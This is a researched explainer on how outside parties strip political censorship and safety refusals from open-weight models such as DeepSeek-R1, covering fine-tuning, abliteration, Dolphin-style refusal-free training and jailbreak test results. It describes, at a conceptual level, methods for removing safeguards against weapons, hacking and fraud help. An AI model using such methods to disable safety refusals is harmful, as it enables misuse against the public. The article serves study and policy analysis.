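# Third-party removal of content restrictions from open-weight AI models

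## Open weights and where content restrictions sit

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China and Meta in the United States have released language models this way. The companies train these models to refuse some requests and to treat certain subjects in a set way. Once the parameters are public, outsiders can remove those restrictions by training the model further or editing it, and thousands of altered copies now circulate online. Some people do this to undo a government's political censorship, and others to remove refusals to help with weapons, fraud or hacking.

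### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a neural network, made of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report* that such models learn from data and do not rely on hand-written instructions. R1's response to a question about Taiwan is computed from its weights as a whole, so its file contains no line reading "decline questions about Taiwan" that somebody could find and delete.

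Training sets the weights in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program scores each prediction as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the score. If the model gave that token a probability of 90%, the score is about 0.1; if it gave one in a thousand, the score is about 6.9. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained to reply as an assistant. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training takes weeks or months on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

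In post-training, the developer trains the base model on example answers and then on human preferences. Human raters compare competing answers, and the training rewards the kind they prefer. If the developer wants the model to decline requests for malware, this is the obvious stage to teach it, by including polite refusals in the examples and rewarding them.

Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training rewrites the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral core, as many people imagine. An experiment by Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, fits this account. They trained a small Alibaba model on 1,000 reasoning examples and mixed in a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 of these answers included, the model gave censored replies to 191 of 200 Taiwan questions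 it had not seen in training. Its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly fell. But the training had side effects that a removable filter would not have. The censorship spread to other political subjects, and the model more often skipped its written reasoning on unrelated science questions.

Outside modification is practical because one stage of training costs much more than the other. Someone who downloads the weights gets the result of the expensive stage for free, and needs only the resources for a much smaller round of training, or for an edit that involves no training.

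### The four places

The earliest place to restrict content is the training data. Makers filter the text before pre-training, and Bengio and colleagues mention removing examples that contain dangerous knowledge. Government censorship can have a similar effect indirectly. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, point out that decades of online censorship have left some material, such as reports of protests, largely missing from the Chinese text on which models train. Restrictions of this sort leave a gap in the model's knowledge, so a modifier has to supply the missing facts rather than remove a refusal.

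The second place is the post-trained weights. The remaining two are in the service through which most people use a model. A company that runs a chatbot usually puts its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's message, and these can tell the model to avoid a subject. The company can also add filters, which are separate programs that check the user's messages and the model's answers. LionGuard 2, a filter that the Singapore government offers to its developers, checks both. The paper *LionGuard 2* (2025) includes a case in which local slang led a model to produce unsafe text despite its training, and the Singapore filter caught what OpenAI's commercial filter missed. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that earlier research suggests the ChatGPT website shows an answer only if OpenAI's separate moderation check does not flag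 it.

A downloaded model keeps only the restrictions that come from gaps in its training data and from post-training. The company's system prompt and filters stay on its servers, and whoever runs the copy can add new ones or use none. In early 2025, for example, India's government announced that it would run DeepSeek's model on national servers under Indian law, according to China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025).

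### One question, on the website and off it

*DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (Meyer, 2025) describes a user asking R1, on DeepSeek's own website or app, about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, where Chinese troops killed hundreds of pro-democracy protesters in 1989. The chatbot began to type out information about the massacre, but then the text vanished and a stock message replaced it: "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." Something outside the weights had removed an answer that the weights produced. Lin attributes this to filters on DeepSeek's servers, which monitor both the question and the reply and can overwrite the reply partway through.

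Naseh and colleagues put much the same question to the openly released R1. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but this time it left the reasoning blank and returned "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question", followed by a sentence about being helpful and harmless. The refusal came from the weights, not from a later step that erased an answer, so anyone who downloads R1 gets it too.

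The two stock messages help identify which layer blocked an answer. A writer for The Spectator Australia got both from DeepSeek's chatbot in a single conversation: the deletion message after a half-shown answer about human rights abuses, and the other in reply to a question about Tiananmen. So the website has both layers. Wording and chance probably explain why it showed any answer about Tiananmen at all. A language model generates each reply partly at random, so the same weights can produce a refusal once and an answer the next time. The filter then removes restricted answers that the model didn't refuse to give.

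Repeating the test on a laptop reveals very little about R1's weights, because the full R1 is too big to run on one. Meyer also tried a copy on a laptop, and it readily discussed the massacre. That copy was one of the small models that DeepSeek made by distillation, which here means training existing Llama and Qwen models on R1's output. Naseh and colleagues gave six of these small models 10,030 questions that R1 censors, and none censored more than 0.3% of them.

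Most of the restrictions on Alibaba's QwQ-32B are applied on the company's servers, while many of R1's are in the downloaded weights. Run locally, QwQ clearly refused 13 of the same 10,030 questions, but it was far stricter on its official website. The comparison is somewhat unfair to R1, since Naseh and colleagues had kept only questions that R1 censored. But they also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and R1 censored more than 90% of the questions on 86 of those subjects.

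### Political or safety, refusal or slant

Safety restrictions are meant to prevent harm, while political restrictions protect a government, a party or an official account of events. The wording of a refusal does not always show which kind it is. For example, R1's stock reply to questions about Tiananmen uses the language of harmlessness, even though answering them has no evident connection with harm.

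Naseh and colleagues sort R1's refusals by comparing R1 with other companies' models. They call the censorship "global" if the other models also decline a question, and "local" if only R1 declines. In practice this is close to the distinction between safety and politics, but it depends on agreement among companies, which could in principle agree on a political restriction.

Confusing safety restrictions with political censorship can invalidate a measurement. Naseh and colleagues examined an existing set of 1,156 questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, an American model, declined about 83% of them, and many were harmful requests in a Chinese setting. A modifier who used that set to check an "uncensored" model would count the loss of safety restrictions as the removal of political censorship.

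Restrictions also differ in what the user sees. The model may refuse to answer, or it may slant its answer through omission, wording or official talking points. When the German broadcaster DW asked DeepSeek's chatbot four questions about Taiwan in Chinese, the chatbot ignored three and answered the other, about Taiwan's political parties, with slogans about national unity. Slant was far more common in the R1 data, where 97.3% of the 10,030 censored answers were stock responses favourable to China and 2.7% were open refusals.

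Refusals are also much easier to count than inaccurate answers. Pan and Xu put 145 questions on Chinese politics to nine models and identified refusals by stock phrases in replies of limited length. To judge the other replies, they had to know the right answer. They marked a reply as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts. A correct reply about Gao Yu, for example, had to identify her as a journalist who was arrested. Some inaccurate replies disputed the question, and others left out the main point. One Chinese model falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. When the questions were in Chinese, about 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for models from outside China. Those models are not subject to Chinese censorship, so some of any model's errors come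 from gaps in knowledge.

A slanted answer can also pass a test of accuracy, because every sentence in it may be true. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese state media, asked R1 in Chinese how many schoolchildren died in badly built schools in the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake. The reply focused on the government's rescue work and sorrow for the victims, and gave no number. The group relates this to what the Chinese Communist Party calls "guiding public opinion", which includes drowning out bad news as well as removing it. The group then tried a smaller DeepSeek model that someone had modified and labelled "uncensored". That model answered but followed the same template, so a model can evidently stop refusing and still keep its slant.

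### Who modifies models, and why

Companies remove content restrictions for a product or for publicity, and they target different restrictions. By May 2025, the American AI search company Perplexity had published *R1 1776*, a retrained version of R1 meant to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship and keep the model's reasoning ability intact. Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, targets safety restrictions. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reported that the company launched a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards in August 2026. Its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists its intended customers as red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), content moderators, researchers and defence contractors.

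Hobbyists mostly want a model that does what they ask. In June 2024 Maxime Labonne posted *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The post is a guide to abliteration, an edit to the weights that suppresses refusal without retraining. Labonne (2024) called Meta's Llama 3 assistants "heavily censored" and complained that refusals make the model less flexible, while granting that they are crucial for preventing misuse. The technique came from researchers studying how refusal works. Labonne credits Arditi and colleagues, who had already shown that refusal depends on a specific direction in a model's internal activity.

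The evidence that criminals modify open weights is weaker. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported in November 2026 that Hugging Face had taken down a model marketed for cyberattacks. This suggests that some sellers expect criminal buyers, but it doesn't show that criminals modify the weights themselves.

Redistributors, a separate group, repackage a model without meaning to change its behaviour, often by quantizing it. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware but loses some precision. R1 1776 fills about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and would fill about a quarter of that at four bits. Perplexity's page on Hugging Face links to 12 quantized versions.

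### Timeline

- **2023:** Llama2-uncensored, an altered version of Meta's Llama 2, is in use; Pan and Xu include it among their models from that year.
- **13 June 2024:** Labonne publishes the abliteration guide.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1.
- **10 February 2025:** China Media Project reports "uncensored" DeepSeek models on Hugging Face.
- **By May 2025:** Perplexity publishes R1 1776.
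- **2025:** Abliteration, the startup, is founded.
- **July 2026:** Hugging Face hosts more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", by Stokel-Walker's count.
- **31 August 2026:** Abliteration launches its model based on GLM-5.3.

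## The restrictions that models from different countries carry

Chinese law requires companies to restrict what their AI services say. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Interim Measures of 2023, which require generative AI to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve values that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The same measures forbid the promotion of terrorism, violence and obscenity, so one regulation covers both political and safety restrictions. According to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the political rules require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) names two earlier sets of rules, the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and provisions on online content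 from 2020, which require filtering and penalise companies that fail to do it.

The 2023 measures apply to services, so a maker has some choice about where to put the restrictions. *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, a page by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, states that companies train the values into their models and add keyword filters. The page cites no official text, but DeepSeek's chatbot does have both layers. Liu and colleagues argue that a company has reason to restrict more than the state itself does. Chinese censors have tended to delete posts that could lead people to act together, but to leave some criticism of the government online because it alerts officials to problems. A company gains nothing from tolerating criticism and risks punishment for a prohibited answer, so it is safer to refuse broadly.

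Makers also test whether their models know the expected answers. According to China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025), the companies' papers routinely mention two Chinese benchmarks, C-Eval and CMMLU, which reflect a shared view of what a model must know to discuss China's political system correctly. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Tencent all reported scores in the 80s or 90s. These scores measure knowledge of the material and are weak evidence of how often a model refuses.

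### DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ in 2025

The most detailed measurements are of R1, which is now an old model. In a May 2025 paper, Naseh and colleagues drew up a list of 96 sensitive subjects with the help of 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but survived in the archive of China Digital Times, a news site that tracks censorship. They collected questions on those subjects from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They then used three American models to screen out harmful questions, put the rest to R1, and kept the 10,030 that it censored.

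In the separate test with 30 new questions per subject, R1 censored every question on 66 of the 96 subjects. The lowest rate was two-thirds, for questions about the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial and farming campaign.

R1's censorship varied with both language and task. When Naseh and colleagues translated the 10,030 questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. When they asked R1 to summarise or translate the deleted articles, it did so without any sign of censorship. R1 could evidently process the forbidden material, and direct questions triggered the restriction.

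DeepSeek's V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored about 13% of the same questions. Much of R1's restriction therefore probably came from its own post-training, although questions chosen to expose R1's restrictions will make any other model look more open than it is.

The same selection effect helps explain why Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the questions. Most of the 13 concerned Tiananmen, so Alibaba seems to have trained only a narrow set of refusals into the weights and handled the rest on its servers. Naseh and colleagues do not establish why the company did this. Their count covers only clear refusals and does not show how many of QwQ's other answers were slanted.

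Even R1's restrictions may depend on more than its weights. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two versions of R1 with a mostly Western group of other models on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects. One version's answers diverged from the group's, but those of the other, a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service, did not. On sensitive American subjects, neither version stood out. If R1's restrictions are in its weights, Amazon's copy should have them too. Different settings, instructions or filters could each produce such a gap, so a censorship rate describes a model as one particular host runs it.

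### Omission without refusal

In February and March 2025, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from the China Digital Times archive as social issues (*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, 2025). They used DeepSeek's API, which lets other software use the company's service. Only 12 topics got no answer, with four producing the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight a blank reply. The error message almost certainly came from a filter on the service, so someone who downloads the weights would not see it.

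In another 72 cases, about 11%, the answer contained none of the words in the topic, although R1 had used at least one of them in its written reasoning. Neither problem occurred with the 20 comparison topics, which included global warming and the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

To find what R1 left out, Qiu and colleagues gave its reasoning to V3 and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1's actual answers about specific events more often lacked words such as "transparency", "oversight" and "media". Its answers on broader themes made more use of "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. This part of the audit is fairly weak, because V3 is a different model with its own tendencies and restrictions. The missing words also include "dimension" and "core", which look more like a difference in style than censorship. The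 72 answers that dropped their topic altogether are better evidence.

The audit is hard to reconcile with the results of Naseh and colleagues, in which R1 gave a stock answer without reasoning first on most subjects. In the audit, R1 reasoned about all but 12 topics. The choice of topics and the wording are the more likely reasons for the difference. More than a quarter of the audit's 646 topics concerned public health or culture, and a request to comment on a "social issue" is closer to an ordinary writing task than a pointed question about Taiwan is. Qiu and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier team had tested distilled models, but this is less likely because those models hardly censored anything.

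### Newer Chinese models

By 2026 slant had become the larger problem in at least one family of models. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine small open-weight models that accept images as well as text. They showed the models politically sensitive photographs, or named the subject in words, and asked for a description. Two AI judges marked whether each reply refused and, separately, whether it advanced the Chinese government's account. One reply, for instance, described a column of tanks in Beijing as a military parade that conveyed national pride. Four of the nine models were successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen:

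| Model | Replies that refused | Replies with official framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Recent Qwen models have few refusals left for anyone to remove. A search for typical refusal phrases caught only 4.6% of the slanted replies.

The trend is somewhat uncertain because the four models differ in size and the last has a different architecture. The later models also write about four times as much as the first, which gives a judge more text in which to find an official phrase. Human experts often disagreed about what counted as official framing, and the AI judges missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts flagged, so the true rates may well be higher. The comparison between countries is even less certain. Chinese models used official framing in 12.9% of replies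 and the others in 4.0%, but there were only two other models, from Mistral and Meta, and the difference was not statistically significant at the level of whole models.

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues tested models with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, set in Beijing and Shanghai, in Washington and Atlanta, or in invented towns. The Chinese models, which included Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, were much more likely to refuse the version set in China. Because the requests were otherwise identical, general caution can't explain the difference.

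The models also refused more often when a request involved organising people, such as a petition campaign, than when it only expressed an opinion. This held even for campaigns in support of the government, which matches what political scientists have found about Chinese censors. But the models also refused some requests for criticism that involved no organising, as the argument about cautious companies predicts.

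Chinese models did not clearly refuse more political requests overall. Liu and colleagues found that the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. But when they reassigned the country labels in every possible way, about a quarter of the assignments gave a difference at least as large, and the difference disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini. They also counted blocks by the companies' services as refusals, so the results for hosted models reflect the services' filters as well as the models' weights. But the sensitivity to China appeared among the open-weight models too.

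There is less public evidence about DeepSeek's V4 generation. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, July 2026) describes tests by CTGT, a San Francisco company. CTGT gave the open-weight V4 Flash 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that did not mention it. V4 Flash refused the politically sensitive questions or gave answers that favoured China. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, it answered that there was no evidence they existed.

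### What the US government measured

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce, tests Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that three DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as four American models did. The absolute rates were low. On one dataset, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. CAISI is not a neutral party. Its announcement quoted the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

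CAISI's next test, published in December 2025, covered Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model went along with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The Chinese figure was much the same as for R1-0528, an updated R1. CAISI had added questions since September, so these scores can't be compared with the earlier ones.

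An earlier study, *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found the same dependence on language. The researchers removed the names, places and dates from 1,200 news stories and turned the stories into general questions. R1's answers contained the most propaganda in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, less in the Traditional script used in Taiwan, and almost none in English. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 heavily censored sensitive questions in English, so the English result probably holds only for questions that avoid the sensitive names. Language also affected the two non-Chinese models tested by Yang and colleagues, where official framing rose from 1.6% of replies in English to 6.4% in Chinese. No Chinese regulator shaped these models' post-training, and a plausible cause is censored Chinese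 text in their training data.

CAISI's more recent reports do not cover politics. Its spring 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capability, security and safety refusals. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected in an August letter to the commerce secretary. He pointed out that the administration's own AI Action Plan directs CAISI to test Chinese models for party talking points and, as appropriate, to publish the results.

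### Russian, American and European models on political figures

Models from outside China also refuse some political requests. In an April 2025 study, Noels and colleagues gave 14 models the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the name of a political figure, using 2,371 names and the official languages of the United Nations. Of about 156,000 answers, 3.3% were refusals.

Two Russian models, Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT, stood out for their very high refusal rates in Russian, and both refused most often about people born in Russia. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the son of former American president Joe Biden, YandexGPT replied that there were many websites on the subject and linked to a search page. Both models often gave word-for-word identical refusals to different questions, which Noels and colleagues take as a sign that a separate filter substitutes a prepared message.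 If they are right, releasing the models' weights would leave much of the Russian restriction behind on the companies' servers.

Among the Western models, Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often, especially when asked about figures from the United States and other developed countries. France's Mistral came next and refused most often in Arabic, while GPT-4o and Claude refused most often in Chinese. Not all of these refusals were censorship. Mistral's model answered a question about Clara Petacci, Mussolini's mistress, by citing the limits of its training data, but the question had misspelt her name.

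Noels and colleagues also looked for omissions. They identified crimes that at least 80% of the models mentioned in connection with a person and checked which models left them out. In English, GPT-4o omitted such an accusation for 9% of the 310 relevant figures from developed countries outside the United States. Claude omitted more than most, but it also gave shorter answers, which have less room for detail. The chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu seldom refused questions about Chinese figures but left a lot out of its answers. All of these models have since been replaced, so the study is better evidence that political restrictions vary by country than evidence of how any current model behaves.

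### Weapons, hacking and sexual content

Open models from the United States and Europe mostly carry safety restrictions, and makers everywhere agree on the most serious subjects. Naseh and colleagues list what the major models consistently refuse: instructions for weapons and explosives, cyberattacks, methods of suicide, sexual material about minors, incitement to violence, and ways to break into systems or steal personal data. Sexual content about adults is not on the list. Makers also prohibit some uses in writing. Meta's licence for Llama, for example, includes an acceptable use policy that bars weapons development and malicious code. Such a policy binds the user, but finding out what the model itself refuses requires separate testing.

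Chinese models have these restrictions too, but often in a weaker form. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a prompt to get around refusals) in its September 2025 tests, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks in developing software exploits, with no openly malicious purpose. Moonshot's larger Kimi K3 did not refuse either, according to a joint British and American assessment that CAISI published in July 2026.

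GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights but ran the American models with their companies' filters switched on, so some of the gap may come from the filters rather than from training. CAISI tried only prompts, and anyone with the weights can also remove the model's refusals, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

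## Removing restrictions by further training

Developers teach a model to refuse requests by training it on example answers, and anyone with the weights can use the same technique to teach it to answer them. The modifier collects questions that the model refuses or evades, pairs each with the answer the modifier wants, and continues training the model on these pairs, a process called fine-tuning.

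The scoring works as it does in pre-training, except that the program usually scores only the answer and not the question. For a question *x* and an example answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the score is

−log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) − … − log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

Each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the next token of the example, given the question and the answer so far.

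Suppose a model asked about Tiananmen gives a 95% probability to opening with "I", as in "I am sorry", and 1% to opening with "In", as in "In June 1989". If the answer in the training example opens with "In", training raises the model's score for "In" in proportion to the gap between its probability and 1, which is 0.99, and lowers the score for "I" in proportion to its current probability, 0.95. Both changes shrink as the model gets closer to matching the example. The first few words are especially important because every later token depends on them, and a reply that starts as an answer will usually continue as one.

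Nobody can write a training example for every sensitive question, so the method relies on the model to generalise. The Taiwan experiment by Naseh and colleagues showed how readily this happens when training adds restrictions. But generalisation also causes side effects. For example, training on politics can affect a model's arithmetic.

The modifier also needs good answers to train on. A model that refuses to help with hacking often already has the relevant knowledge, so the training only has to stop the refusals. When the restrictions are political, the example answers may have to supply both the facts and the framing, so whoever writes them has a lot of influence over what the model will say.

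### Perplexity's R1 1776

Perplexity released R1 1776 on 18 February 2025, a few weeks after R1 itself. In a blog post quoted by eWeek, the company wrote that it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". Its example was a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 made no financial forecast and repeated China's claim to Taiwan. The retrained model gave a detailed financial analysis, including the risk of Chinese retaliation against American companies.

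To build the training set, human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity then developed a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to recognise those topics in several languages, and used it to select 40,000 prompts. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes these as users' prompts that had already triggered censored answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the classifier only marked them as sensitive. If the second description is more accurate, R1 may already have been answering some of them properly.

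Each prompt needed a factual answer and a chain of reasoning leading to it, because R1 normally writes out its reasoning before answering. Perplexity called this one of the hardest parts of the project. As The Decoder points out, the company has not disclosed where the answers and reasoning came from, so outsiders can't check the text used to change the model's answers about Chinese politics.

Perplexity built a test set of more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges assessed how likely a model was to evade each question or give an overly sanitised reply. The company reported that R1 1776 dealt with the sensitive subjects fully, that it performed on par with R1 on several benchmarks, and that the retraining had "no impact on its core reasoning capabilities".

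A company that chooses both the training topics and the test questions can easily miss topics it didn't think of. The better evidence for R1 1776 comes from Microsoft, which tested it against its own retrained version of R1. Microsoft had an incentive to show that the rival model was still censored, but found that it answered 99.1% of the questions. Microsoft's tests gave less support to the claim about reasoning. *The "uncensored" Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing* reports that the restrictions returned in some quantized copies.

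### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft (2025) finished collecting its training data in March 2025 and released MAI-DS-R1 in April. The company wanted the model to answer more political questions and to refuse more harmful requests. It trained the model on about 350,000 examples in many languages, covering topics where people had reported bias in R1, and on 110,000 examples of safe behaviour and refusal from Tülu 3, a public collection of post-training data.

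According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the model's page on the company's Azure cloud service, R1 itself produced the reasoning and answers for both sets. This is surprising, given how many political questions R1 refuses, and Microsoft does not explain how it got usable answers. It could have reworded the questions, or asked repeatedly and kept the best replies. R1 summarised and translated censored articles when Naseh and colleagues asked it to, so it can write about these subjects in some circumstances. But R1's answers may also be slanted, and Microsoft warns that the new model may retain biases from the original.

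Microsoft ran two main tests of the restrictions. The first used 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics that R1 blocks. Microsoft measured the share of prompts that each model answered and scored the answers from 0 to 4 on how well they addressed the question. The second test used 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and measured how often a model produced the requested content. Microsoft also ran standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

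| Microsoft's measure | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered on blocked topics | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Relevance of those answers (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| School mathematics in English | 97.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| School mathematics in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |

Microsoft's written summary of these results says that MAI-DS-R1 "blocked 99.3% of samples, matching R1-1776", but "blocked" should read "unblocked". Microsoft defines the measure as the share of previously blocked prompts that a model now answers, and it labels the row in its results table "% uncensored". The relevance scores also support this reading, because a model that refused nearly every question could hardly have scored 3.62 out of 4.

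Neither measure on blocked topics tests whether an answer is true. A fluent, relevant answer that repeated the Chinese government's position would count as uncensored and could get the top score for relevance. Microsoft therefore has good evidence that retraining removed the refusals but little evidence about whether the answers are slanted. R1 answered 30.7% of the prompts before retraining, so the set evidently includes many questions that R1 refuses only sometimes, or that only resemble ones it refuses.

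The HarmBench percentages correspond to 141 successful requests out of 320 for R1, 154 for R1 1776 and 67 for MAI-DS-R1. The rise for R1 1776 is small enough that chance could explain much of it, and 8 of the 13 extra successes were requests for misinformation. Perplexity seems to have left R1's already weak safety restrictions roughly unchanged.

Microsoft's retraining made a large improvement, but 39 of the 74 successes it eliminated were requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which have little to do with danger. Successful requests about chemical and biological threats fell from 15 to 6 out of 42, while those about cybercrime fell only from 27 to 20 out of 52. Microsoft separately checked the reasoning that the models write before they answer, where harmful details can appear even if the final answer is a refusal. The success rate in the reasoning fell from 39.4% to 13.4%. Customers who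 use the model through Azure also get filters on prompts and answers by default, but people who download the weights do not.

R1 1776's loss in Chinese was confined to one of the mathematics tests, a set of 250 school-level word problems, of which it solved 21 fewer than R1. It lost almost nothing on the English version, and all three models got the same score on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems. Microsoft calls the Chinese result a "significant regression" but does not explain it. Perplexity's training may have disrupted how the model works in Chinese, the language of many of the prompts that R1 censors most heavily. MAI-DS-R1 went through a similar process without any such loss, so such damage is avoidable.

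Part of the loss might also come from the format of the answers rather than the arithmetic, because a model gets no marks for a correct answer that the software can't read. During the HarmBench test, Microsoft's software failed to parse 20 of R1 1776's answers, compared with 4 of R1's. MAI-DS-R1's score on a code-completion test also suggests that format affects these results. It got 54%, about twice R1's 26%, although Microsoft describes no training data about programming. Differences of a point or two in tables like this one probably mean nothing.

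### Multiverse's DeepSeek R1 Slim

In November 2025, Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that sells software for shrinking AI models, introduced DeepSeek R1 Slim, a smaller version of R1 with the censorship removed and lower running costs. Tangermann, in *Researchers Hack DeepSeek to Speak Freely About Tiananmen Square*, reports that the company removed 55% of the weights, which would be about 369 billion of R1's 671 billion. Multiverse Computing's *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025) gives the reduction as more than 300 billion weights.

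The compression uses tensor networks, a mathematical tool from quantum physics that replaces a large grid of numbers with several smaller grids linked together. In the simplest case, a 1,000-by-100 grid and a 100-by-1,000 grid can replace a 1,000-by-1,000 grid of weights if their product is close enough to the original. This reduces the number of weights from a million to 200,000. The replacement is never exact, so the model loses accuracy. Multiverse then retrains it to recover that accuracy, a step the company calls healing.

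Multiverse claims that its software also located the weights that stored R1's political restrictions and removed them. The claim is difficult to assess because the software is proprietary and Multiverse also retrained the model during healing. Retraining alone can remove political refusals, as it had for R1 1776, and Multiverse does not describe the data it used. If that data included frank answers about Chinese politics, or just very few refusals, the healing itself could have removed many of the refusals.

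Multiverse published less evidence than Microsoft did. It reports minimal loss of accuracy on six standard benchmarks and illustrates the removal of censorship with example answers. One example that Tangermann describes is a question about Xi Jinping's removal of presidential term limits. The original model repeated government talking points, while the modified model discussed the dangers of concentrated power. Multiverse also states that R1's safety protections remain intact, but describes no test with harmful requests. Customers could use the model through Multiverse's service or Amazon's marketplace.

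According to Tangermann, outside experts who discussed the model with MIT Technology Review were concerned that the most influential open models now come from China and that their built-in censorship is reshaping the information people receive. Tangermann adds that any claim of complete removal is open to doubt because Chinese censorship may already have affected much of the text on which these models trained. A few answers about Tiananmen and Xi Jinping would not reveal the resulting gaps in a model's knowledge, because a great deal of uncensored text on those subjects exists in English.

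### Dolphin and the Venice edition

The developer Eric Hartford created the Dolphin models by further training open-weight models, such as Mistral's, to remove refusals in general, including those the original maker added for safety. A common method is to train a model on example conversations that contain no refusals. The examples don't have to mention dangerous subjects. Because every reply begins as an answer, training lowers the probability of the words that open a refusal, and the model becomes less likely to refuse on other subjects too.

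The best documented Dolphin model is the Venice edition, which Hartford produced on commission for Venice.ai, a company that sells access to uncensored models. It is based on Mistral-Small-24B, a French model with 24 billion weights. The research company 10a Labs, in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), describes the method as a mixture of specialised fine-tuning and orthogonalization. Orthogonalization edits the weights and belongs to the same group of techniques as abliteration, so the result is only partly due to retraining.

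Venice gives that result as a refusal rate of 2.2%. Without the rate for Mistral's original model on the same questions, the figure does not show how many refusals the modification removed. It also measures only how often the model refuses, so a model that gave useless answers could do just as well. Microsoft would have considered a refusal rate that low on HarmBench a failure.

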